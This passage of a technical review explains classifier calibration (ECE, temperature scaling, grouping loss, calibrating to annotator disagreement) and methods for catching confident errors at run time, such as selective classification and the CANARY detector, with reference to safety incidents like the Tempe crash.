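But the theorem applies only to labels, not to confidence. A classifier could raise the probability of "cyclist" gradually from 1% to 99% over the film, so that the label changed when confidence was near 50%. The unavoidable inconsistency would then be harmless if the system responded cautiously to low confidence. It becomes a confident error only if the low-confidence range is so narrow that no frame falls within it, or if the system chooses its action from the label alone. Adding an "uncertain" label would not remove the inconsistency, but neighbouring frames could then lead to a label and a request for help instead of two opposite actions.

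### Merged representations in the accident record

The experiment with new subtypes is the closest laboratory match to the Tempe crash. If Uber's training data contained few people pushing bicycles, a person doing so would have been a nearly unseen subtype of "pedestrian", which could explain why the system never gave her that label. This explanation fits the rest of the record less well. The software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", but if it had consistently confused her with a bicycle, the label should have stayed "bicycle". Uber's system also combined three kinds of sensor over several seconds, while Su and colleagues studied single photographs and caution that they have not tested object detection.

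The evidence that different things looked the same to the system is stronger for the Patriot battery's mistake about the Tornado and for Ford's monitoring of the Philadelphia driver, because the few measurements each system used left out the difference that mattered. But people chose the Patriot's criteria, so findings about how training discards information do not explain that error.

The inspector general concluded that the software at Kenwood High School had reacted to the student's hand, and this looks like a shortcut. Omnilert could test this by showing the software many hands in the same position, holding different objects or nothing. By contrast, the chest drain shortcut in medicine is well documented, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe harm to patients only as a possibility.

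The direct test for the Tempe crash would be to run the recorded sensor data through the original software and compare the features it computes for the woman with those it computes for known cyclists and pedestrians. The public record does not include these feature values.

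## If a classifier is calibrated, can its confidence be trusted?

Calibrated confidence can be trusted on average but not for each prediction. Even if 99% of the labels given with 99% confidence are right, most of the errors may involve one kind of input, such as people pushing bicycles, and the average would not show this.

### How to measure calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* between 0 and 1:

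probability that the label is right, given a confidence of *p* = *p*

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that no finite test set can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value and few predictions share the same one. They instead sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

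ECE = sum over all bins of (share of predictions in the bin × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

Suppose that a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and that we use three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
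| Above 2/3 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.055 or 5.5%. The top bin matters most for a system that acts on high scores, and it contains 70 errors where its average confidence implies 35. The bottom bin has the largest gap, but the classifier is underconfident there, and a sensible system would send those cases to a person anyway. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is meant for high-risk uses. In this example, it would measure the gap in the harmless bottom bin.

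The usual ECE also checks only the winning class. For the dark shape on the road, it would test the 84.4% for "shadow" but not the 4.2% for "pedestrian", which the decision to brake depends on. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) lists two stricter definitions. One requires the probability of each class to be calibrated separately, and the other requires the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated jointly. Both need more data. The paper's own tests had only about 50 images per class, so they too were limited to the winning class.

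### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax step. The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a separate set of labelled examples, without changing the trained network. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it.

With *T* = 2, the logits for the dark shape fall from 4, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of "shadow" falls from 84% to 63%, and that of "pedestrian" rises from 4% to 14%. The label is still "shadow", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Temperature scaling therefore never corrects a wrong label, although the changed probabilities may affect how a system responds to it.

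Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well when Guo and colleagues tested it in 2017. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 110-layer network for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, the ECE fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that fitted thousands of parameters instead of one raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted a small validation set.

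They also found that deeper and wider networks, and networks trained with less weight decay, tended to be more overconfident. An old five-layer network was much better calibrated than the 110-layer one, though less accurate. The researchers did not claim to have shown what caused the overconfidence.

### Newer networks and new conditions

Later work suggests that newer networks aren't always more overconfident. According to *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that the newest non-convolutional networks, including vision transformers, were well calibrated. But a transformer may not stay calibrated after further training on a new task. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer and an older type of network, a ResNet-50, on photographs from CIFAR-10. The best temperature was 2.04 for the transformer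 and 2.03 for the ResNet, which means dividing the logits of both roughly in half. This is only one pair of networks, but it is a good reason to measure calibration again after fine-tuning.

A change in conditions is a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test images come from the same source. Ovadia and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2019 and, according to Tao and colleagues, found that several popular methods of estimating uncertainty became significantly less well calibrated under distribution shift.

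A single temperature can't correct a classifier's confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the previous section's experiment with new subtypes, the ImageNet network's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 2.4 points on familiar subtypes and by 21.6 points on new ones. A temperature that removed the first gap would leave most of the second, while one high enough to remove the second would make the network's confidence on familiar images far too low. A developer could fit a separate temperature for each set of conditions, but the system would then have to recognise which conditions it was in, and its failure to recognise unfamiliar inputs caused the overconfidence.

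### Where the errors can hide

Even without any shift, a perfectly calibrated classifier can be dangerously wrong about one kind of input. Suppose it makes 10,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.99, and 200 of them concern people pushing bicycles.

| Inputs | Predictions | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pushing bicycles | 200 | 80 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 20 | 99.8% |
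| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

The ECE is zero because the classifier states 99% confidence and 99% of its predictions are right. But in the slice of 200, 99% confidence implies two errors, and the classifier makes 80. Recalibration cannot separate the slice from the rest, as with the bicycles and people with identical features in the previous section.

This case is more hopeful, though, because the slice only has to match the other inputs in confidence. If its features still differ, a developer can use them to find it.

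Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the damage from such hidden variation the grouping loss, a term from earlier work in statistics. It is one of three parts of a classifier's total error:

total error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss arises when average confidence doesn't match accuracy. The irreducible loss comes from randomness that no classifier could predict. If we measure error by squared differences, the grouping loss is a variance, the average squared difference between each prediction's true chance of being right and the average chance among predictions with the same confidence.

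For the example, suppose that every prediction in the slice has a 60% chance of being right and every other prediction has a 99.8% chance. The grouping loss is

0.98 × (0.998 − 0.99)² + 0.02 × (0.60 − 0.99)² ≈ 0.0031

The grouping loss, which measures hidden variation, is 0.0031, almost a third of the total squared error of 0.0099. The calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss may look too small for a classifier that misclassifies 40% of people pushing bicycles, but it is also an average, so a rare slice contributes little to it however badly the classifier does there.

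### Measuring the hidden variation

We can observe whether a prediction was right but not its true chance of being right, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower limit for the grouping loss. They take predictions with similar confidence and split them into regions according to their features in the network's next-to-last layer, using a decision tree, which divides data by a series of yes-or-no questions. They fit the tree on one half of the data and compare the regions' accuracy on the other half. If predictions in one region are right 80% of the time and those in another 60%, all at a stated confidence of 70%, the classifier has a grouping loss. The method subtracts the differences that would arise by chance in small regions. It gives only a lower limit because it misses any variation inside a region.

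The researchers applied this to 15 published image networks. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, most of the networks had a substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after a standard correction, but only because strong overconfidence in one part of its feature space cancelled out underconfidence in another. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the regions partly reflected how realistic an image was. A vision transformer with slightly better accuracy had a lower estimated grouping loss, so two networks that score similarly on the usual measures can differ in grouping loss.

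On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same networks showed little or no grouping loss. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic showed grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, but no sign of it on familiar topics. These results are fairly reassuring for systems used in the conditions they were built for, but they do not prove that no dangerous slice exists. The estimate of grouping loss is a lower limit, and a slice as small as 2% could easily go undetected inside a larger region.

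### Calibrating every group

One remedy is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018. It requires a classifier's confidence to match its accuracy overall and within every group that an efficient computation can pick out from the inputs. In the example, a multicalibrated classifier could no longer give people pushing bicycles a confidence of 0.99, provided that "person pushing a bicycle" was one of those groups. However, Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guaranteeing the right probability for each individual input is impossible in general.

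Multicalibration can use groups defined by information that the network's own features have lost, such as whether an image was taken at night or whether radar shows an object moving sideways. It can't protect a group that the available data doesn't distinguish from the rest.

Checking calibration group by group can also take a lot of labelled data. Exposing a known bad slice takes few labels. Among 30 labelled pictures from the slice of 200, the classifier would be wrong on about 12, whereas a confidence of 0.99 implies one error at most. Confirming that a group is fine takes many more. To measure an accuracy near 99% to within half a percentage point, with the usual 95% margin of error, a developer needs about 1,500 labelled examples from that group on which the classifier's confidence is about 0.99. If the group makes up 2% of traffic and the developer collects images at random, they would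 have to label about 75,000 images.

The number of groups can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no properties, such as night, rain and carrying something large, give 1,024 combinations. Checking each combination to the same precision would take about 1.5 million examples, most of them from combinations that are hard to find on the road. Checking each property separately would need far fewer examples, because one image can count towards several groups, but it could miss a poorly calibrated combination within a group that looks well calibrated overall.

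### Why better calibration may not find more errors

If a system requests help when its confidence is low, its wrong predictions need to score lower than its right ones. Calibration does not require this. Suppose two classifiers each make 100 predictions and get 90 right. The first gives every prediction a confidence of 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to identify the ten wrong labels. The second gives 0.99 to the right labels and 0.95 to the wrong ones. With one bin for each score, its ECE is 10.4%, yet a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error.

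Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods for improving calibration also help detect errors. One method, mixup, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Another, focal loss, gives less weight during training to examples the network already classifies well. The ranking score in the table is the AUC for using confidence to tell right predictions from wrong ones, where 50% is no better than guessing.

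| Network (CIFAR-10) | Training | ECE | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.8% |
| ResNet110 | Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% |
| ResNet110 | Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 2.96% | 92.9% |
| DenseNet | Mixup | 1.39% | 91.2% |
| DenseNet | Focal loss | 1.36% | 92.3% |

Calibration improved in every case, but confidence never became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other classes, harmed the ranking most, cutting the ResNet110's ranking score from 90.8% to 81.9%. The researchers found that both mixup and label smoothing lowered the networks' confidence in their right answers. This brought average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also moved the scores of right answers into the range of wrong ones.

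Zhu and colleagues call such methods "more of a hindrance than a help" for detecting errors. That is fair for label smoothing but too strong for focal loss, whose effect on the ResNet110 was far smaller than the variation between training runs. The result also depends on the threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, the ordinary ResNet110 accepted 45% of its wrong ones and the mixup version accepted 41%. That difference may be due to chance, and it is more worrying for safety that both versions accepted over 40% of their errors.

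Temperature scaling has little effect on the ranking of predictions by confidence. With two classes it has none, because a larger gap between the logits means higher confidence at any temperature. With more classes, two predictions can swap ranks. For example, one input might have a single close rival class, 1 logit behind the winner, while another has nine distant rivals, each 3.3 logits behind. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75, but a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.62 and 0.37. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, such swaps did not improve the ranking overall. Even choosing the temperature using the test labels barely helped.

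However, calibration and ranking can improve together. Zhu and colleagues improved both by steering training towards "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes barely increase the loss. This lowered confidence in wrong predictions and mostly preserved it in correct ones.

A similar conflict affects methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many of them make networks underconfident about familiar images they classify correctly, which makes errors on familiar images harder to pick out. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image into another. It made a network slightly more accurate and better at spotting unfamiliar images, but worse at ranking its errors below its correct predictions by confidence.

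Ranking cases by confidence can help a lot even when calibration barely improves accuracy. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) studies a network that classifies the cargo of viruses used in gene therapy. Calibration raised the network's accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%. Sending the least certain 34.5% of cases to a person caught 72.5% of the errors and left an error rate of 6.9% among the remaining cases, down from 16.8% overall. The comparison is a little unfair to calibration, which is meant to correct probabilities rather than labels, and the study is a working paper with only 310 validation samples. The paper's reliability score has an elaborate geometric derivation but depends only on the highest probability, so a plain threshold on confidence would have picked out the same cases.

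A hospital that can review 5% of its scans will review the least certain ones whatever their exact scores, so it only needs the classifier to rank scans well by certainty. The probabilities themselves must be accurate when an action depends on a fixed threshold, as when a car should brake if the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.001.

### Calibrating to a majority vote

So far, each prediction has been either right or wrong. When experts disagree about an input, the majority vote usually decides which. Tao and colleagues show that calibrating a classifier to majority votes can make its confidence worse.

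Their demonstration uses the artificial data from the first section, which has two unambiguous clusters and one ambiguous cluster split 70 to 30 between two classes. They trained a small network on the majority labels, then applied three standard corrections, also fitted to majority labels. They measured ECE once against the majority labels and once against labels drawn from the true probabilities.

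| Correction | ECE against votes | ECE against the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Platt scaling multiplies and shifts the logits, and histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. All three methods improved the measure developers normally check but worsened the one that reflects the real uncertainty. Almost all the remaining error was in the ambiguous cluster.

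The votes cause this by lowering the fitted temperature. As with one-hot labels in training, the loss in the ambiguous cluster keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%, so these points pull the temperature down. With a target of 0.7, any confidence above 70% would pull it up. In this example the fitted temperature was 0.62, which multiplies every logit by about 1.6. The uncorrected network was closer to the truth because it was underconfident relative to the votes.

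Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that votes always bias the temperature downwards when the network already gives the winning label more probability than the experts do. They also argue that the error grows with disagreement. Their measurements on three combinations of data and network agree with this.

The same bias appears in real data, in a milder form. CIFAR-10H adds labels from about 51 people to each test photograph in CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50, the best temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority votes and 3.18 when fitted to the full spread of labels. Both temperatures lower the network's confidence, but the one fitted to majority votes doesn't lower it enough. Suppose only two classes are plausible and their logits differ by 6. The network's original confidence is 99.8%, which falls to 95% at a temperature of 2.03 and to 87% at 3.18. A system with a 90% threshold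 would act on the 95% score but send the 87% score to a person.

### Using the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to keep temperature scaling and replace the votes with the full spread of labels. On CIFAR-10H, this cut the ResNet-50's ECE against people's labels from 4.29% to 1.51%. Tao and colleagues also tried three other remedies:

- Fit the temperature to one randomly chosen person's label for each input.
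- Fit a richer correction, called Dirichlet-Soft, which recombines the logits of all classes, to the full spread.
- If only votes exist, take some probability away from the winning label and spread it evenly over all classes. The amount depends on how unsure the network is of the winning labels on average.

The table gives the ECE against people's labels on the two collections with real annotators. For each pair of sentences in ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether the first implies the second.

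| Data and network | Temperature from votes | From one random label per input | Dirichlet-Soft | Votes with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 1.45% | 1.25% | 1.57% |
| CIFAR-10H, vision transformer | 4.48% | 0.81% | 0.72% | 2.37% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 10.55% | 2.82% | 2.57% | 4.16% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63% | 3.20% | 3.19% | 2.65% |

Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 71% to 84%. The results for single labels may matter more in practice because single labels are cheap. One person's label is a poor guide to how people in general would label that image, but over many images, randomly chosen people pick each label about as often as the full set of labels implies. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 images were enough to bring the ECE below 2%. A developer who can afford only one label per calibration image can therefore still capture the disagreement if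 a different, randomly assigned person labels each image. Paying several people per image and storing only the winning label costs more and gives a worse result.

More flexible corrections did not compensate for being fitted to the wrong target. When fitted to votes, the same matrix correction did worse than plain temperature scaling in seven of eight tests, and a method that chose a separate temperature for each input did worse in all eight.

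The evidence is weaker for medicine. Tao and colleagues report that Dirichlet-Soft reduced error by 55% to 87% on two collections of skin images, but the dermatologists' opinions in these tests were synthetic. No public study records how several doctors read each image in the larger collection, so the researchers generated nine opinions per image from a table of how often each diagnosis is typically mistaken for another. Under this table, a melanoma is labelled "melanoma" 73% of the time whether the image is a textbook case or a borderline one, although real doctors would agree on the textbook case and disagree about the borderline one. The test labels came from the same table, which favours a method that can learn how often each class is confused with the others. The results support the general argument, but the size of the gain in a real clinic is unknown.

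The method that needs only votes was less reliable on these images. It cut the error by 77% in one test but by only 9% in another, where it gave a temperature of 3.98 instead of the 2.68 obtained from the full spread. It works only if the network's uncertainty roughly matches people's, and that match can be weak, as the first section described.

### What real dermatologists add

Better medical evidence comes from conformal prediction, a related method that gives a set of possible labels instead of one. It chooses these sets so that a stated share of them contain the right label, as the next section explains. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to skin conditions, using rankings of the plausible conditions by real dermatologists, who often disagreed.

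When the researchers used the top-voted condition as the right answer and aimed for 72% coverage, the sets covered the dermatologists' actual assessments only about 62% of the time. The guarantee held for the top-voted conditions, as expected in theory, but not for the dermatologists' underlying opinions. As in the remedy for temperature, the researchers drew several labels for each calibration image in proportion to the doctors' opinions, then used those labels to choose the sets. This closed the gap in their experiments.

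The mathematical guarantee for combining several labels per image is weaker than the experiments suggest. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), averaging the evidence from all the labels can double the permitted share of misses. For a target of 72% coverage, the permitted share rises from 28% to 56%, so the guaranteed coverage falls to 44%. The paper proposes a different measure of evidence, the e-value, which restores the 72% guarantee.

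All of these remedies make a classifier match expert opinion, which may differ from the truth. If seven of ten dermatologists call a lesion malignant, a classifier calibrated to their opinions should give it a 70% chance of being malignant. Biopsies might show that 95% of such lesions are malignant, or only 40%. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and say that expert opinion is often the best target available, because finding out a patient's actual condition can require invasive and expensive tests. Developers of driving systems can sometimes find the true answer more easily. People may disagree about a dark shape 60 metres ahead, but a camera image from two seconds later will often show whether it was a person, and developers can use that answer instead of the vote.

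## Can a confident error be caught while the system is running?

A running system has no access to the right answer, but it can abstain, which means not acting on the labels that seem least reliable. Abstention stops a wrong label only if some score, computed while the system runs, ranks that label below most of the right ones. The usual score is the classifier's confidence, which is already high for a confident error, so catching one requires other evidence.

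### When should a classifier refuse to answer?

The classic answer is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Let *p* be the probability that the chosen label is right, *E* the cost of a wrong label and *R* the cost of abstaining, and let correct labels cost nothing. Acting on the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, so abstaining is cheaper when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *E*. Rearranged, the rule is:

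abstain if *p* < 1 − *R* ÷ *E*

If a wrong label is 100 times as bad as asking a person, the system should abstain whenever *p*, the classifier's reported probability that its label is correct, is below 0.99. This rule treats all wrong labels as equally bad, and it needs an accurate *p*. In a confident error, the classifier reports a *p* above the threshold for a wrong label, so the system does not abstain.

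Selective classification pairs a classifier with a score, which need not be a probability, and gives a label only when the score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a label, and risk is the share of those labels that are wrong.

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions and 50 are wrong. Rejecting the 100 least confident predictions removes 35 of the errors and leaves 15 among the other 900. Those 15 are the confident errors, which the system acts on. The table continues the example with invented figures for stricter thresholds.

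| Predictions rejected | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 15 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 70% | 9 | 1.3% |
| 500 | 50% | 6 | 1.2% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Here the first 100 rejections cut the risk by two thirds, but the next 400 barely change it because the remaining errors have confidence scores about as high as those of the remaining correct answers. A score that ranked every error below every correct answer would have removed all 50 errors with 50 rejections.

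Researchers often summarize the risk-coverage curve by its average height, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which they multiply by 1,000. For a classifier with 5% errors, a random score gives an AURC of 50 and a perfect one gives 1.3. A lower AURC can come from a better score or from a more accurate classifier.

### What the detectors read

The simplest detector is softmax confidence. A similar one uses the largest logit, taken before softmax. This keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards and which is often low for unfamiliar inputs.

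An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. If they disagree, or if their average confidence is low, the system abstains. Running several networks takes a lot of computation, so developers sometimes use Monte Carlo dropout instead, which runs one network many times with different parts randomly switched off.

Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. One such measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to the average features of a class, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction.

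An "out-of-distribution score" is any of these scores used to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that recognising such inputs is different from catching errors. If a classifier that tells apes from bears labels an ape of an unfamiliar breed "ape", the input is unusual but the label is right. The usual tests for out-of-distribution detectors would still count flagging it as a success.

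### Why plain confidence was hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues found that four research communities claimed to detect unreliable predictions but tested their methods differently. They ran the leading methods through the same tests, using ordinary images, damaged images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across all of these tests.

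The table shows some of the results for their convolutional networks, measured by AURC (lower is better). ConfidNet is an extra network trained to estimate the probability of the correct class.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, damaged images | Wildlife cameras, ordinary images | CIFAR-100 with new classes (TinyImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 5.6 | 93 | 62 | 321 |
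| Average confidence over 50 dropout runs | 5.2 | 81 | 53 | 318 |
| Largest logit | 6.4 | 94 | 90 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 5.3 | 89 | 143 | 285 |

ConfidNet did slightly better than plain confidence on CIFAR-10, the kind of data its inventors had used, but far worse on the wildlife photographs. The largest logit helped only when the new images were very different from the training data. Averaging over dropout runs helped in most of these tests, but for a vision transformer that detected tumours in tissue images, it worsened the AURC under changed conditions from 63 to 304.

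Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that whether dropout helps depends on the number of classes. When they compared the best configurations, dropout made errors harder to detect with ten classes and easier to detect with 200.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can hide differences between confident predictions. With two classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds confidence to exactly 1 once the logits differ by more than about 17. All such predictions then tie for the highest confidence, whether they are right or wrong. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions and cut the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, from 94.9% to 85.9%. Systems that rely on high scores can largely fix this, and easily, by switching to 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before computing confidence.

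Softmax confidence did better than the alternatives, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues it still let through over 40% of the errors at a threshold that accepted most correct answers.

### Does a second score help?

Confidence and out-of-distribution scores tend to catch different problems, so a system can accept an input only if it passes both checks. Li and colleagues tested this on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting any accepted unfamiliar image as an error. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence cut the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) from 98 to 77 when the unfamiliar images were clearly different from the training classes, but only from 241 to 226 when they were similar.

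Even these gains are optimistic, because a real system has to fix its thresholds in advance. The measure is calculated with the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result look worse.

Thresholds for accepting a classifier's answers can work poorly on a different kind of unfamiliar image from the one used to set them. Li and colleagues set the thresholds for a CIFAR-100 network using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then tested it with handwritten digits. The F1 score, which is high when a system accepts many right answers and few wrong ones, was 24.4% with softmax confidence alone and 26.0% when a second score was added. Using both scores with thresholds chosen on the test images would have raised it to 31.9%, so setting thresholds on the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered the F1 score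 by more than the second score raised it.

Better training can help as much as a better detector. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, blends and distorts the training images, looks for flat minima and averages the network's weights over time. With softmax confidence alone, SURE+ lowered the AURC on images resembling the CIFAR-100 classes from 202 to 173, while the best second score for the ordinary network lowered it only to 196. On clearly different images, the two approaches were about equal, at 314 and 313. Some of the gain came from higher accuracy, which rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

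Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reach a similar conclusion from a much larger comparison of detectors, finding that the structure of the learned features mattered more than how sophisticated the score was. Their images were small everyday photographs, so the detectors may rank differently in a hospital. They cite a 2025 medical benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues, with 14 data sets and 24 methods, in which scores based on features beat those based on probabilities in most scenarios.

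### What a single confidence number leaves out

A newer detector, CANARY (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*), looks for evidence the network has computed but not reflected in its confidence. The paper's main network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, represents each image with 768 features, which softmax confidence reduces to one number. At any point in the space of these features, confidence rises fastest in one direction, and a very small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves confidence practically unchanged.

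Altitude on a hillside behaves in the same way. It changes as a walker goes up or down the slope but stays the same along a contour, so the walker can't tell from altitude alone how far along the contour they have gone.

The claim holds only for small steps from a given image, because the direction in which confidence changes fastest differs between images and a larger step can change confidence. The same is true of any smooth single-number score, including CANARY's own. The figure of 767 therefore shows only that confidence could leave out useful evidence. Shin and Kim accept this and treat whether it does as a question for experiments.

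Those experiments varied how a detector measures distance, which directions it uses and which training images it compares with. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images improved the ranking score by 5.6 points when the detector worked alone. When the detector was combined with confidence, the same change added only about 0.2 points. The class comparison mostly measured how well the classes separate, which confidence already reflects.

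The evidence that remained useful was in directions that do little to separate the classes. For example, an image may have all the features that distinguish a bicycle from other vehicles but still be an unusual picture of a bicycle in other ways.

### How CANARY works

CANARY needs no retraining. Before use, it collects the features of all the training images that the network classified correctly. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which those features vary most, and removes the first 512. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions, which Shin and Kim call the residual.

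When a new image arrives, the network chooses a label as usual. CANARY takes the image's residual and measures the distance to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored training images of the predicted class. A long distance means the image is unusual for the predicted class.

Distance and confidence have different units, so CANARY converts both into percentiles using correctly classified validation images. A confidence percentile of 0.50 means that half of those images had lower confidence. A residual percentile of 0.01 means that only 1% of them lay further from their neighbours. The final score is

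score = *w* × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − *w*) × ln(residual percentile)

The weight *w* is the only number fitted to the validation images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across the main networks, so confidence had the larger weight in all of them.

Suppose two images both have a confidence percentile of 0.50, but the first has a residual percentile of 0.50 and the second 0.01. With a weight of 0.70 on confidence, they score −0.69 and −1.87. The second image's score is the same as that of an image at the 15th percentile on both measures. With a weight of 0.95, the second image scores −0.89, the same as an image at the 41st percentile on both. CANARY therefore corrects strongly for some networks and only slightly for others.

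### What CANARY achieved

Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet under 77 conditions each, 385 in all. The 77 conditions were 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths, plus two collections of difficult images, ImageNet-A (natural photographs that are unusually hard to classify) and ImageNet-R (the renditions from the previous section). Their main measure was the excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect score so that a more accurate network gets no advantage. CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions. By the ranking score it did so in 379, and its worst loss was 0.02 percentage points.

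Many of the gains were small too. The table gives the average ranking score over the 77 conditions.

| Network | Weight on confidence | Confidence alone | CANARY | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 0.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 83.89% | 84.01% | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 85.31% | 85.76% | 0.45 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 82.98% | 83.77% | 0.79 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 0.88 |

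For ViT-B/16, a gain of 0.08 points means that CANARY correctly orders about eight more out of every 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Its largest gain in the main results was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-R, where it raised the ranking score from 81.3% to 84.1%. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 reached only 55.6% with CANARY, which is little better than guessing.

CANARY helped most when the network's confidence ranked errors poorly. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. One version was slightly more accurate, but its confidence ranked errors less well. CANARY improved that version's ranking under changed conditions by 0.42 points, compared with 0.08 for the other version. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate roughly how much CANARY would help. This pattern comes from tests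 on nine ImageNet networks, so it may not hold for very different ones.

Another detector may do better than CANARY if the developer knows what conditions the system will face. On ImageNet-R with ViT-B/16, a score called fDBD, based on distances to the decision boundaries, reached 85.6%, while CANARY reached 82.9%. But in other conditions fDBD fell as much as 6.6 points below plain confidence. CANARY is the safer choice when nobody can predict the conditions, which is the usual situation for a car.

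The stored examples take up only about 0.6 gigabytes, and a check adds only around 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

These results are a good reason to add such a check where confidence is weak, but they don't show that it would prevent accidents. The tests used everyday photographs. The ranking score covers errors at every level of confidence, so it doesn't measure how many errors CANARY would catch when confidence is above a threshold such as 99%. Shin and Kim also say that CANARY cannot catch an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

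### Measuring ambiguity with the shape of the training data

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, proposes a different design that combines an input's position relative to the decision boundaries with its position relative to the convex hull of the training set in feature space. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points.

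Each part of the check can catch points that the other misses. If the training data form two separate clusters, the empty space between them also lies inside the hull, so the first part would pass a point there. The second part would flag that point if it were close to a boundary. A point far outside the hull can be far from every boundary and have high confidence, but the first part would flag it.

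This design compares an input with the outline of the whole training set, while CANARY compares it with its nearest neighbours in one class. An input could lie well inside the outline and still be unlike any training example of its predicted class. Shin and Kim did not include this design among the 19 methods they compared with CANARY, so their results don't show which of the two catches more errors. Yousefzadeh writes in the abstract that the measure may detect "a considerable portion" of a model's mistakes, but gives no figures there.

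### Giving a set of labels instead of one

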